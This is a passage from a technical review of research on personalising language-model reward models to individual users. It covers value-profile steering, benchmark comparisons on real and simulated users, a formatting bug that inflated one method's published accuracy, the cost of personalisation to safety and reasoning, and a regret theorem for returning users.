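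The table gives the accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version on two datasets of real people's choices, filtered to favour users whose preferences leave room for personalisation.

| Reward model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |
| P-GenRM, one evaluation | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| 16 own evaluations | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| 32 own evaluations | 75.6% | 67.7% |
| 16 own, 8 from similar users | 75.9% | 68.1% |
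| 16 own, 16 from similar users | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| 8 from similar users only | 66.9% | 57.7% |

Adding data from eight similar users to 16 of the user's own evaluations improves accuracy by one or two points, about as much as adding 16 more of the user's own evaluations. This improvement is close to the margin of error, which is about 1.7 points on Chatbot Arena. Adding 16 similar users makes the result worse, presumably because the additional users are less similar.

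On Chatbot Arena, the method also did worse than the pooled model when it had fewer than three past choices from each user. It reached 60% with one choice, 65% with two and 73% with three, and a fourth made no difference.

### Profiles from a values questionnaire

All of these methods infer what people want from their reactions to particular responses. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, instead start with a psychological questionnaire about values. They use the refined version of Schwartz's circle of values, which has 19 values in four broad groups:

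- openness to change, such as independence and stimulation
- self-enhancement, such as achievement, power and wealth
- conservation, such as security and tradition
- self-transcendence, such as caring for others and protecting nature

The theory assumes that everybody holds all of these values to some degree and that people differ in their priorities. It does not rank the values as better or worse.

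The questionnaire contains 57 short descriptions of people, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each person resembles them. In the resulting profile, each value's score is its average rating minus the respondent's overall average. A positive score means that the value matters more to the respondent than their values do on average. From a representative sample of 959 Americans, the researchers chose 152 profiles that were as different as possible, eight for each value. This selection tests the method on a wide range of priorities, but the results may not reflect how well it works for typical people.

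The researchers also had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In one, the organiser of a coastal town's summer festival is excited by a plan for a night-time water-sports show but worries about the seagrass and nesting birds nearby. To see how common these conflicts are, they examined 10,000 opening messages from real chatbot users. Only 92 asked for personal advice, and 23 of those contained one.

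### Choosing the values that matter for a question

For each question, a language model rates the relevance of each value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The system multiplies this rating by the user's score for the value and steers the answer towards the two values with the highest products. The table gives an example with an invented user and the festival question.

| Value | User's score | Relevance | Product |
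|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Stimulation | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Independence | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Protecting nature | −0.7 | 1 | −0.7 |

The answer should favour stimulation and independence. Achievement matters most to this user, but it is not relevant to the question. If applied literally, though, the rule ranks an irrelevant value first for somebody with negative scores on every relevant value, because the irrelevant value's product is zero.

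Poole and Jahanbakhsh steer the model in three ways:

1. **Prompting.** The prompt names and defines the two chosen values. It also names up to two relevant values that the user cares less about, and tells the model to give them lower priority.
2. **Activation steering.** For each value, the researchers compare the model's internal activity on responses that express the value and responses that do not. They add the difference to the model's activity while it writes.
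3. **Fine-tuning.** For each value, they train a small set of extra weights with direct preference optimisation, using about 137 pairs of responses, and switch on the sets for the two chosen values.

The researchers tested the second and third methods both alone and combined with the prompt. For every profile, they used each method to answer 132 questions kept out of training. GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value. The table shows the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's own scores. Its last column shows GPT-4o's rating, from 1 to 5, of how logical the Llama answers were.

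| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Logic (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, party and ethnicity | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 4.0 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 3.6 |
| Selected values in the prompt | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.35 | 3.8 |
| Activation steering and prompt | 0.48 | 0.54 | – | 3.2 |
| Fine-tuning and prompt | 0.52 | 0.59 | – | 3.4 |

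### Why a few values beat the full profile

The prompt with selected values did better than the full profile on all three models, although it contained less information. The researchers' explanation is that a list of 19 values dilutes the few that matter and leaves the model to identify them.

Another of their tests suggests a more specific reason. When they removed the low-priority values from the prompt, its correlation on Llama fell from 0.36 to 0.295, close to the full profile's 0.292. So naming two relevant values was about as good as listing all 19, and the advantage came from also naming what the user would give up. This makes sense for questions about conflicts, because almost everyone likes both excitement and nature to some extent, and the answer depends on which one they put first.

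The comparison also somewhat favours the selected values, because the same kind of relevance rating determines both which values the system targets and which count towards the result.

Human readers noticed a much smaller difference. In a check with 51 people, the selected values scored 4.62 out of 6 in the personalised answers and 4.44 in the ordinary ones. The readers compared ordinary answers only with prompted ones, so the stronger methods might have had a more visible effect. The researchers did not ask whether people preferred advice that matched their own values, because many other things affect whether a reader likes an answer. The study shows that a model can express a person's priorities, but not whether doing so serves the person better.

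### Whose values were harder to express

The methods worked less well for people who put self-enhancement first. With the full profile in the prompt, Qwen's correlation was 0.17 for people whose top value was dominance and 0.52 for those whose top value was concern for everyone. The best method raised these correlations to 0.52 and 0.68. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that models behave cautiously and considerately by default, so values that fit this behaviour are easier to bring out.

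Much of the gap existed before any steering. Qwen's unpersonalised answers had correlations of −0.04 and 0.17 for the two groups, so the best method improved the dominance group's result slightly more than the other's. The improvement was smaller for people who put achievement first, whose correlation rose from 0.08 to 0.47.

The automatic judge also gave lower marks for logic to answers that favoured personal ambition, which may partly reflect bias in the judge. When 52 people rated a sample of answers, they gave the fine-tuned ones 3.9 on average, while the judge gave them 3.4.

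### Readable profiles and real people

The main attraction of these methods is that a person can read what the system has inferred about them and object. Sorensen and colleagues provide some evidence that corrections would work, since changing the meaning of a profile changed the predicted ratings in sensible ways. But of the systems described here, only the dialogue about respect had real users correct the system's account of them. A readable profile also reduces privacy if the generator belongs to another company, because that company receives a plain description of what the user cares about, although the user could edit it first.

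A written profile can also lead to stereotyping, because a language model may fill the gaps in a short description with whatever it associates with that sort of person. Demographic details make this especially likely, but they add very little. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's tests, they were no more useful than having no information about the user. Sorensen and colleagues also found small and mostly insignificant gains, except for political opinions, where party affiliation was informative. A system can therefore usually leave out demographic details with almost no loss.

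Grouping people by their inferred values worked better in that study, but only on some topics. Eight groups predicted political opinions and toxicity ratings about as well as individual profiles did. They predicted moral judgements much less well, where people's values were too varied to sort into a few types.

The most impressive results also come from simulated users. In POPI's main tests, the true preferences were a written description, such as "child" or "expert", and the judge marked answers against it, so a short summary can capture such a user almost completely. A few sentences may not capture a real person, even if that person writes them. In a preliminary test on part of PRISM, Zhang, Lin and colleagues gave o3 what participants had written about themselves, and its accuracy rose from 62.4% to 63.2%. With what participants had written about how an AI should behave, it reached 64.2%.

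## How much do personalised methods gain when tested on real people?

The teams that developed the methods reported most of the gains described so far, and many of those teams tested on simulated users. Since 2025, other researchers have compared several of the methods on the same data. On real people's choices, they mostly found small gains, no gain, or a loss compared with a pooled reward model. They found large gains mainly in data where users had opposite tastes.

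### How much room is there to improve?

Dong and colleagues compared eight methods, ranging from one reward model shared by all users to a separate reward model for every user. Most of the methods were built on Llama 2 7B, a language model from 2023. Only one of the three datasets they used, the Reddit post summaries, contained real people's choices.

| Dataset | Users | Items with any dissent | Items with at least 30% dissent | How often a majority vote matches a user |
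|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated users | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 existing reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |
| Reddit summaries | 5 people | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |

Dong and colleagues call the most that personalisation could add the "room for personalization". It is the gap between the pooled model's accuracy and the person's own consistency. If somebody gives their usual answer 90% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, no model can predict more than 90% of their choices. (Asked the same question twice, this person would repeat the first answer only 82% of the time, since 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the repeat rate is lower than the ceiling.)

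In none of the datasets did people judge the same pair twice. Dong and colleagues estimate from research on questionnaires that human consistency is probably no higher than 0.9. If so, personalised methods could beat a perfect predictor of the majority vote by only three to nine points for the five people who judged summaries. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so personalised methods can gain more when tested on them.

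The results fitted this reasoning. Where users strongly disagreed, the methods differed in accuracy by up to 36%. On the summaries, all but one performed about equally well. The exception, which put three of the user's past choices in the prompt and asked Llama 2 to predict the next one, did little better than chance on every dataset.

The best method overall learned a description of each user together with a model shared by all users. It beat the second-best method, which trained a separate reward model for each user, by up to 6%. Sharing information between users therefore added fairly little in this test, which is unsurprising because each user had supplied thousands of pairs. Sharing should help more when each user has supplied only five pairs.

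Average accuracy also hid how well each method worked for unusual users. One of the eight users in Personal-LLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. A separate model captured this user's preferences well, the method with the best average accuracy captured them only partly, and the pooled model failed to capture them.

The researchers used 30, 100 or 300 pairs from each new user. A small network trained to predict users' choices from a few examples came close to the accuracy of a separate model trained on a user's full data. Finding the most similar existing user and borrowing that user's reward model barely beat the pooled model. The test used only Personal-LLM's artificial users, so it is weak evidence of how many pairs a real person would have to provide.

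### Personalised and pooled models on PRISM

Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested the main few-example methods on PRISM's real conversations in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. They trained the methods on data from 1,232 participants and adapted them to 139 others, who had about 15 pairs each. Their first measure, ranking accuracy, is the same as held-out accuracy.

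| Reward model | One test pair per person | Full test set |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, scored at the last token | 77.9% | 64.5% |
| PReF | 74.3% | 62.7% |
| PAL | 70.7% | 62.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.4% | 60.3% |
| LoRe, alternating training | 67.2% | 60.3% |
| LoRe | 66.0% | 56.5% |
| Pooled, averaged over all tokens | 62.1% | 59.2% |
| Separate small network per user | 52.8% | 49.7% |

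The first column shows the paper's headline result, that every personalised model did worse than the pooled one. But that result uses only one test pair from each of 139 people, because another of the researchers' measures took a lot of computation. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about seven points, so 77.9% and 74.3% are hardly distinguishable. The full test set is better evidence, and the pooled model still leads there by 1.8 points.

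The table also shows how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. The two pooled models differ in whether the score comes from the response's last token or from an average over all its tokens, which makes a difference of 5.3 points on the full test set. A developer who compared PReF only with the weaker pooled model would have reported a gain of 3.5 points from personalisation.

The comparison is not a perfect replication. The reward models had only 0.5 billion parameters, and the methods might have ranked differently with larger models. Rezk and colleagues also trained LoRe without the large existing reward model it normally starts from, and changed PReF so that it could score a single response.

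Still, a difference in data explains part of the conflict with earlier results. Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on PRISM with extra judgements from a language model, while Rezk and colleagues used only the participants' own choices. PReF's starting step has much less information to use when no two people have judged the same pair.

### The error behind LoRe's published accuracies

In the most striking result on real people, Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71% of new users' choices on PRISM, compared with 61% for the pooled model. LoRe used an average of fewer than four pairs per person.

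Eldagla and colleagues found a formatting error in the code released with that work. The code stored each preferred response as text but each rejected response as a list, so the model received rejected responses wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. Held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem because the test pairs had the same flaw.

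With the released code, accuracy was about 98%. When Eldagla and colleagues formatted both responses identically, it fell to about 59%, roughly the same as the unadapted reward model that LoRe builds on. They also corrected an error in LoRe's optional penalty on scoring rules that differ from that model's. The code had taken the model's rule from an internal layer instead of the layer that produces the score.

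According to Eldagla and colleagues, LoRe's developers indicated in private correspondence that the formatting bug had affected their published figures. Rezk and colleagues also report that the released code does not reproduce the PRISM results. The bug does not explain everything, since the published accuracy was 71% rather than 98%, and a pooled model trained on the same files should have learned to use the brackets too. But the ten-point gain on PRISM can no longer be used as evidence.

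On corrected data from Community Alignment, LoRe mostly memorised its training pairs. It predicted 99.5% of those pairs correctly and about 61% of new ones, three percentage points below the existing reward model.

### Measuring the personal part separately

A personalised model can beat its starting point simply because it has learned what this particular population likes. To separate this effect from personalisation, Eldagla and colleagues wrote user $u$'s score as

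$$r_u(x,y) = e(x,y)^{\top}\, V(\bar{w} + \delta_u)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of 4,096 numbers that an existing reward model uses to represent the response, and $V$ turns them into a few shared features. The weights $\bar{w}$ are the same for everyone, and $\delta_u$ is the user's deviation from them. If the shared weights on brevity and caution are (1.5, 0.5), a user with weights (2, −1) has a deviation of (0.5, −1.5). Setting every deviation to zero after training makes the model treat all users alike, and the change in accuracy shows how much the deviations contributed.

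On Community Alignment, with 200 annotators and a median of 225 pairs each, the personal part of the model did not measurably improve held-out accuracy, which changed by −0.07 percentage points (±0.19). The shared part did help, and put the model three points above the existing reward model.

The researchers checked whether the lack of gain came from the penalty that keeps deviations small, which might have suppressed real differences, or from users having too little data. Removing the penalty still produced no gain (−0.0012), and there was also none among the 141 users with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

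They then adapted the model to 60 new users, keeping the features and shared weights fixed.

| Pairs from the new user | Shared weights only | With personal deviation | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Five examples lowered accuracy by 0.012, about as much as results varied between runs. This is best read as no benefit, though the model may have been fitting noise. The system would have done at least as well for a new user by ignoring their answers and using the population's weights.

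A result like this could mean that there were no individual differences to find or that the method could not find them. To find out which, Eldagla and colleagues tested the method on their 60 artificial users with conflicting preferences. Accuracy was 0.40 higher when they predicted a user's choices with that user's own weights than with those of another user chosen at random. On PRISM and Community Alignment, the difference was about zero. The artificial users were an easy case, though, because the researchers had dropped every pair on which a user was nearly indifferent.

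In a second check, they planted a preference in PRISM itself. They took the numbers representing the real responses, removed any existing preference along one direction, and made two groups of users favour opposite ends of it. The planted signal was half the size of a typical difference between two responses, and each user had 15 pairs. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. So 15 pairs are enough to reveal a strong preference of this kind, and the method would very probably have detected one if PRISM's participants had differed in that way.

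### A benchmark with known personal criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,830 questions that people asked online, each with a list of what the asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that followed the list and one that avoided it. The benchmark tests whether a reward model prefers the first.

Five annotators scored the responses from 1 to 5. On the personal criteria, the good responses averaged between 4.8 and 4.9 and the bad ones about 1.5. Both kinds scored well on factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness.

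Gemini 3 Flash did best in all three subject areas, scoring 75.9% on questions about lifestyle and personal development and 72.4% and 75.5% in the other two. The models date from early 2026 or before, so newer ones may do better. Reward models that other researchers had designed for personalisation scored between 49% and 68% after being retrained for this test.

The 75.9% comes from a comparison in which the models saw nothing about the user, so it shows how far general good sense goes towards guessing what a person wants. Many personal criteria are things most people would like, such as advice to talk to one's supervisor about a problem at work. The rejected responses were also generally somewhat worse, with helpfulness scores of 4.3 to 4.6, against 4.9 to 5.0 for the chosen ones. Even simple classifiers that saw only features of style, such as sentence length or the frequency of common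 function words, reached 61% to 65%.

When Ma, Gao and colleagues gave Gemini the asker's true criteria, it chose correctly 98% to 99% of the time. Models can therefore apply a person's criteria almost perfectly, and the roughly 20 points they otherwise lose come from not knowing those criteria. Most general reward models did worse when the researchers pasted the user's past questions into the prompt. A separate model trained to infer likely criteria from those questions recovered the loss and often improved on the original score.

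The benchmark has only one question per user, which severely handicaps methods that learn from someone's repeated choices. The researchers had to rebuild some of these methods to run them. Gemini also wrote the responses it was judging, which may have helped it. The personalised models' low scores therefore do not show how well they would do with a normal history of each user's choices.

### Does a better ranking produce better writing?

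Chatbot users want good answers, and ranking other people's answers correctly is only a means to that. Training a separate language model for each user would cost too much, so Rezk and colleagues studied reward-guided decoding, which uses the reward model to steer the choice of each token as the language model writes. For every likely next token, the system adds the logarithm of its probability to the reward model's score multiplied by a constant, then picks the token with the highest total. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 61% and 30%, with logarithms of about −0.5 and −1.2. If the reward model scores them 0.2 and 1.0 and the constant is 1, the totals are −0.3 and −0.2, so the system picks the less likely token.

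Their second measure, policy accuracy, applies this rule to complete responses that a user has already judged. It adds up the totals for each response over its tokens and checks whether the preferred response has the higher sum. The table compares both measures on the Reddit summaries for a language model with 1.7 billion parameters.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
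| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| Separate small networks, averaged | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Pooled | 73.7% | 60.3% |
| Variational preference learning | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| No reward model | – | 64.6% |

LoRe is the clear exception to the negative results. It beat the pooled model by nearly nine points at ranking and was the only method in the table that improved on an unguided language model. PAL was even better at ranking, at 87%, but it cannot steer a language model word by word.

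Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in this data as simple, binary and stylistic. LoRe reached only 67% on new users when Bose and colleagues used the same public collection, so the version Rezk and colleagues used was evidently much easier to predict. LoRe's success shows that shared features can work when people fall into two opposite camps, as they did in PAL's test on longer and shorter summaries, but not that they work for the more varied judgements in PRISM.

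For the other methods, ranking accuracy was a poor guide to policy accuracy. Rezk and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare how the two measures ordered each pair of methods. On the summaries, τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.31 depending on the language model's size, so the measures agreed about which of two methods was better only 54% to 66% of the time. On PRISM, τ ranged from 0.17 to 0.29. There, variational preference learning ranked responses less well than the pooled model, but its policy accuracy was about the same (64% to 66%, compared with 64.5%).

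Ma, Gao and colleagues also found a loose connection between reward models' benchmark scores and the quality of the results of using the models. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 responses, and then to train a language model. The rank correlations were 0.26 for picking responses and 0.37 for training. Both were higher than the correlations for two older personalised benchmarks, but with only six models, neither is distinguishable from chance.

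### Comparing generated text with what people wrote

Policy accuracy still uses existing responses, so Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from researchers' abstracts and their titles to test newly written text. A system receives examples of a person's earlier choices, writes a title for a new abstract, and scores higher the closer its title is to the real one.

The score, ROUGE-1, measures how many individual words two texts share. If the real title is "Learning Values from Few Examples" and the system writes "Learning Human Values from Examples", four of the five words in each title match, so the score is 80. ROUGE-1 ignores word order and doesn't count synonyms as matches.

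| Method | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 40.3 | 44.9 | 45.5 |
| Guided by pooled model | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Guided by LoRe | 41.4 | 45.1 | 46.0 |
| Random past examples in the prompt | 38.2 | 45.6 | 47.4 |
| Most relevant past examples in the prompt | 40.0 | 46.8 | 48.9 |

At 7 billion parameters, in-context learning with retrieved examples beat the best reward-guided method by about three points. The smallest model could not use the examples. The same limitation may explain why in-context learning failed for Dong and colleagues, who used an older model and asked it to predict a choice rather than write.

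The pooled model and LoRe produced equally good titles, although the pooled model ranked 85% of title pairs correctly and LoRe only 66%. The ranking test had little to do with personal taste, because the rejected title in each pair came from a different paper on a similar subject. A model could often find the right title by checking which one fitted the abstract. This helps explain why the pooled model ranked titles well and why that skill did not help it imitate an author.

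The advantage of in-context learning is also hard to interpret, because a researcher's past titles reflect both their style and the vocabulary of their field, and matching either one increases word overlap. Prompting with another researcher's titles on the same subject would have helped to separate the two effects, but the comparison did not include this. Matching someone's titles is also very different from matching their values. In practice, the result still favours the simpler method, which needs no reward model and works with any capable language model.

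The experiment also exposed a flaw in a common test of reward-guided decoding, in which the same reward model steers the text and then scores it. The pooled model improved 99.9% of the titles according to its own scores, but the improvement measured against the real titles was half a point at 7 billion parameters.

### What readers thought of personalised answers

Word overlap is a crude substitute for asking people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) collected human judgements at each step of a system that describes users in text. They used 550 real conversations from 50 chatbot users, and models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

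In the first step, a model reads a person's old conversations and lists lasting facts and preferences. Annotators found problems with 22% more of the items from real conversations than from the artificial ones that most tests use. Over half of the doubtful items were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that a user was learning French. Others mistook details of a task for facts about the user. In one case, a model recorded that a user had five years of marketing experience, a detail that came from a fictional cover letter.

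At the second step, the model selects the items relevant to a new question. Different models' selections agreed well, but the models marked 20% to 40% more items as relevant than people did. At the last step, people judged the personalised answer no better than a generic one in 54.6% of cases, whereas language models used as judges widely preferred the personalised version. Reward models trained on the human ratings reproduced them only modestly well.

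This is a reason for caution about POPI and other methods whose main results come from an automatic judge. At least the first step seems fixable. In a small trial on 250 items, a checker trained on people's judgements sent doubtful items back for revision, and the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90%.

The people judging agreed only moderately with each other about the listed items. They also had to imagine what would suit somebody else, because the chatbot users were anonymous. A user might notice a benefit that an outsider would miss, or be annoyed by something an outsider would accept. PReF's small trial with volunteers is one of the few tests in which people judged answers meant for themselves.

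### The personalisation tax

Fitting a model to one user can also make it worse at other things, which Dong and colleagues call the personalisation tax. They took a reward model that already performed well on safety and reasoning and trained it further on a single user's choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, a public test of whether a reward model prefers the better response in general chat, reasoning and safety.

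On the two artificial datasets, where personalisation had a lot to change, the models became much better at predicting the user but lost up to 20% on safety and reasoning. Personalisation had little to change on the Reddit summaries, and safety and reasoning stayed roughly the same.

Personalisation barely reduced the model's safety or reasoning for the only real people in the study, but it also gained them almost nothing, so the data don't show how much safety or reasoning would be lost if a real person gained a lot. The artificial users also had no reason to value safety or sound reasoning consistently. A real user who likes informal answers would presumably still want the arithmetic to be right, and training on a broader sample of that person's choices might preserve more of the model's abilities.

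Dong and colleagues measured the tax in reward models, not in finished answers. Finished answers may show a similar loss, since those that Poole and Jahanbakhsh personalised by fine-tuning also got lower marks for logic. Methods that freeze the shared features and fit only a few weights for each user change less of the model, so they might lose less. But a user's weights could still favour a feature that is associated with unsafe answers.

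### What could the negative results have missed?

Eldagla and colleagues give each user linear weights on fixed representations of the responses. They do not take their results to rule out individual preferences that are weaker or that these representations encode differently.

For example, a user might want blunt answers about car repairs and gentle ones about grief. If half of their choices favour bluntness and half favour gentleness, the best single weight on bluntness is about zero, the same as for a user who doesn't care about bluntness. The model could do better only if the shared features already distinguished bluntness about cars from bluntness about grief.

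The representations may also be a problem. They come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues' test suggests that such models leave out much of what people disagree about. The two checks with planted preferences cannot settle this, because Eldagla and colleagues built those preferences from directions in the same representations, so the representations were certain to capture them.

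A lack of variety in the responses is a less convincing explanation. It could account for a negative result on PRISM, but the personal part also added nothing on Community Alignment, a dataset that Zhang, Milli and colleagues designed to offer people more varied answers.

The objection about linear weights also does not apply to all of the evidence. Rezk and colleagues adjusted the language model during training instead of keeping its representations fixed, and variational preference learning can combine a user's description with a response in non-linear ways. Variational preference learning and PAL still ranked PRISM's responses less accurately than the better pooled model, although some doubt remains because the reward models were small.

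Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, offer the best evidence that a different approach can find larger gains. They had a 7-billion-parameter language model write 64 answers to each prompt and compared these with what the user had written. The tasks included headlines, tweets, answers to long questions and explanations of product recommendations. The best of the 64 was usually much closer to the user's own text than a typical one, so the model could already write suitable answers and the difficulty was picking them out. General reward models achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the nine datasets.

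The researchers then trained a small non-linear network to pick the answers. It took as input the language model's internal representations of the prompt, the user's history and each answer, and learned to predict how much the answer would overlap with the user's text. It had about 3 million parameters, compared with 7 or 8 billion for the four general reward models, but it beat all of them on every dataset. It also beat them on a second measure of word overlap that it had not been trained on. Results were usually better for users with longer histories, as one would expect if the network was learning from those histories.

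Beating a general reward model does not prove that the network learned individual differences. It trained on text from each dataset, so it could also have learned how tweets or headlines are usually written. The study's closest equivalent to a pooled model was a general reward model with 8 billion parameters that the researchers retrained on the same answers. That model did better than the small network on all nine datasets, but it also saw the users' histories, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the histories contributed. Ma, Zhang and Zhao leave a study with human readers to future work.

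## What must be true for personalisation to scale to very many users?

A chatbot with a billion users has to learn about hundreds of thousands of times as many people as took part in PRISM or Community Alignment. Serving them all is partly a statistical problem, since other people's choices have to make it easier to learn from each user, and partly a problem of storage and computing.

### A theorem about returning users

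A theorem from May 2026 addresses the statistical problem. It uses the same model of shared features $\phi$ and personal weights $w_u$ as PReF, with both unknown at the start. In each round a user makes a request, the system shows a few responses, and the user picks one with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model (or its extension to longer lists). The learner is greedy, meaning it refits the model to all the choices so far and favours responses that now score highly. It never shows a response just to gain information.

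Regret measures how much worse the learner's choices are for the user than the best available ones. If the best response to a request would score 3 for the user and the learner's top-ranked response would score 2.2, the regret is 0.8. If a system keeps making mistakes at the same rate, its total regret grows in proportion to the number of requests. If total regret is bounded, the system must eventually make almost no mistakes.

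The theorem makes this depend on the diversity of the users. Between them, they must care about every aspect of the features that could change somebody's best response. A simple version of the condition, which is sufficient but not necessary, is that for every direction $v$ other than zero,

$$v^{\top} G\, v = \mathbb{E}_u\big[(w_u \cdot v)^2\big] > 0, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}_u\big[w_u w_u^{\top}\big]$$

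So there is no combination of features to which every user is indifferent. The full condition ignores combinations that never affect a best response. It compares the true model with rivals that have different features $\phi'$, and requires

$$\liminf_{r \to 0}\; \inf\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(w_u \cdot (\phi'(x,y) - \phi(x,y))\big)^2\Big] > 0$$

The infimum is taken over every possible truth and every rival whose weights are within $r$ of the true ones but whose recommendations cause at least a fixed average regret. Each prompt's average is subtracted from both sets of features, which does not change any choice. In words, a rival that would give people worse recommendations must also give noticeably different scores.

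If the condition holds, the greedy learner's total regret stays below a fixed limit however long it runs. A learner that works from a fixed set of past choices needs on the order of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ choices to reduce average regret to $\varepsilon$, so reducing it from 0.01 to 0.001 takes about as many extra choices as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01. If the condition fails, then by the theorem total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learner in a broad class.

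### Can the condition fail?

The proof for the failing case uses two possible populations with almost the same weights and scores, but different best responses to a fixed share of requests. A learner would need a very long time to tell the two populations apart.

However, the theorem also assumes that each user's best response beats the runner-up by at least a fixed margin. If that margin is one point, a rival model cannot change the best response without getting some score wrong by at least half a point. A finite set of users keeps returning, so such an error will show up in their choices. A lemma in the part of the proof about past choices proves this without assuming any diversity. It shows that a model that causes regret must also predict choices worse by at least a fixed amount. Another part of the proof shows that this property is equivalent to the diversity condition. The condition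 therefore always holds under the theorem's other assumptions, and the logarithmic lower bound does not apply to any population those assumptions allow.

What remains is a useful guarantee for returning users, but it says little about scale. The number of choices it requires, counting all users together, is

$$n \ge \frac{1}{c}\ln\frac{2\Delta N}{\varepsilon}, \qquad c = \frac{\gamma^2}{128\,(\ln K + 2B)^2}$$

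Here $\Delta$ is the largest possible regret, $N$ is the number of models the learner must tell apart, $K$ is the number of responses shown, and $B$ is the largest possible score. The crucial quantity is $\gamma$, the smallest amount by which a model that makes wrong recommendations mispredicts people's choices. With two responses, scores between −1 and 1, and $\gamma = 0.01$, each tenfold reduction in regret requires another 21 million choices.

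A larger population makes the guarantee weaker. With ten times as many users, one misjudged person contributes a tenth as much to the average error, so $\gamma$ can be ten times smaller and $1/c$ a hundred times larger. The formula then requires at least ten times as many choices from each person. The true requirement is probably far lower, since bounds of this kind are loose, but the theorem does not show that learning about one user gets easier as others join.

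Another assumption is that the learner finds the best-fitting model exactly, which no practical method guarantees when features and weights are both unknown. Regret counts only the response ranked first, although the system keeps showing people other responses while it learns. Scores must also be linear in each user's weights, which excludes anyone whose tastes depend on context in a way the shared features miss.

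### Ten simulated users

In the main simulation accompanying the theorem, ten users with ten hidden features made 400,000 choices between pairs of responses, about 40,000 each. The three runs differed in how strongly the system favoured high-scoring responses.

| Strength | Total regret at 200,000 rounds | Total regret at 400,000 rounds | Round of last mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37,805 | 37,805 | 102,781 |
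| 1 | 40,630 | 40,902 | 379,720 |
| 2 | 41,351 | 41,362 | 225,496 |

Regret almost stopped growing, as the theorem predicts. But a logarithm also rises by only 6% between 200,000 and 400,000, so these runs could not rule out a small logarithmic term. The simulated users were also fairly decisive. Given their best response and the runner-up, they would have picked the best at least 73% of the time, and typically 90%.

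A second simulation fitted the model to up to 100,000 past choices from 10, 50 or 100 users. Regret fell roughly exponentially as the number of choices grew, in line with the theorem. Even with 100 users, though, 100,000 choices is 1,000 per person, far more than the median of 19 comparisons in PRISM. A larger population did help in one way, because its choices tested every feature to a meaningful degree. The average squared weight in the direction that users cared about least rose from 0.12 with 10 users to 22.8 with 100.

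### Newcomers with unfamiliar tastes

That kind of coverage matters most for new users, but the theorem applies only to users seen in training. Bose and colleagues report accuracy separately for the two groups.

Suppose the features are brevity and caution, and three earlier users have weights of (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (0.5, 0), so caution doesn't affect their choices. A model that learned brevity and an irrelevant second feature would predict those choices as well as the true model does. A new user with weights of (0, 3) would pick the more cautious of two equally brief responses 95% of the time. If the learned features don't capture caution at all, the model predicts 50%, and more answers from this user can't help because the model has no weight for caution.

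Even if earlier users all care about caution, their choices can't separate it from brevity if everyone makes the same trade-off between the two. If every earlier user had weights of 2 on brevity and 1 on caution, their choices would reveal only the total, 2 × brevity + caution. No single weight on that total can represent somebody who likes brevity and dislikes caution. Earlier users don't have to disagree about caution, though, since weights of (2, 1) and (−1, 1) would be enough to separate the two features.

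A large population makes rare tastes more likely to appear in the data. If one person in 1,000 cares about a feature, a group of 100 raters has a 90% chance of including no such person, while 10,000 raters will include about ten. Those ten still supply only 0.1% of the choices, and a model limited to a handful of features will probably capture more common differences instead.

The earlier bound from Barreto and colleagues applies to newcomers. In the example with 100 raters who gave 100 answers each, it limits the gap between training and population loss to 0.043. Unlimited answers from the same people would lower that limit only to 0.042, whereas unlimited answers from 10,000 people would lower it to 0.003. Their analysis also shows that when everyone has the same preferences, a personalised model may need more data than a pooled one to do as well.

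The experiment with simulated users could not reveal a coverage problem. Every user had a view on all 13 properties, so every rater's choices carried information about all of them.

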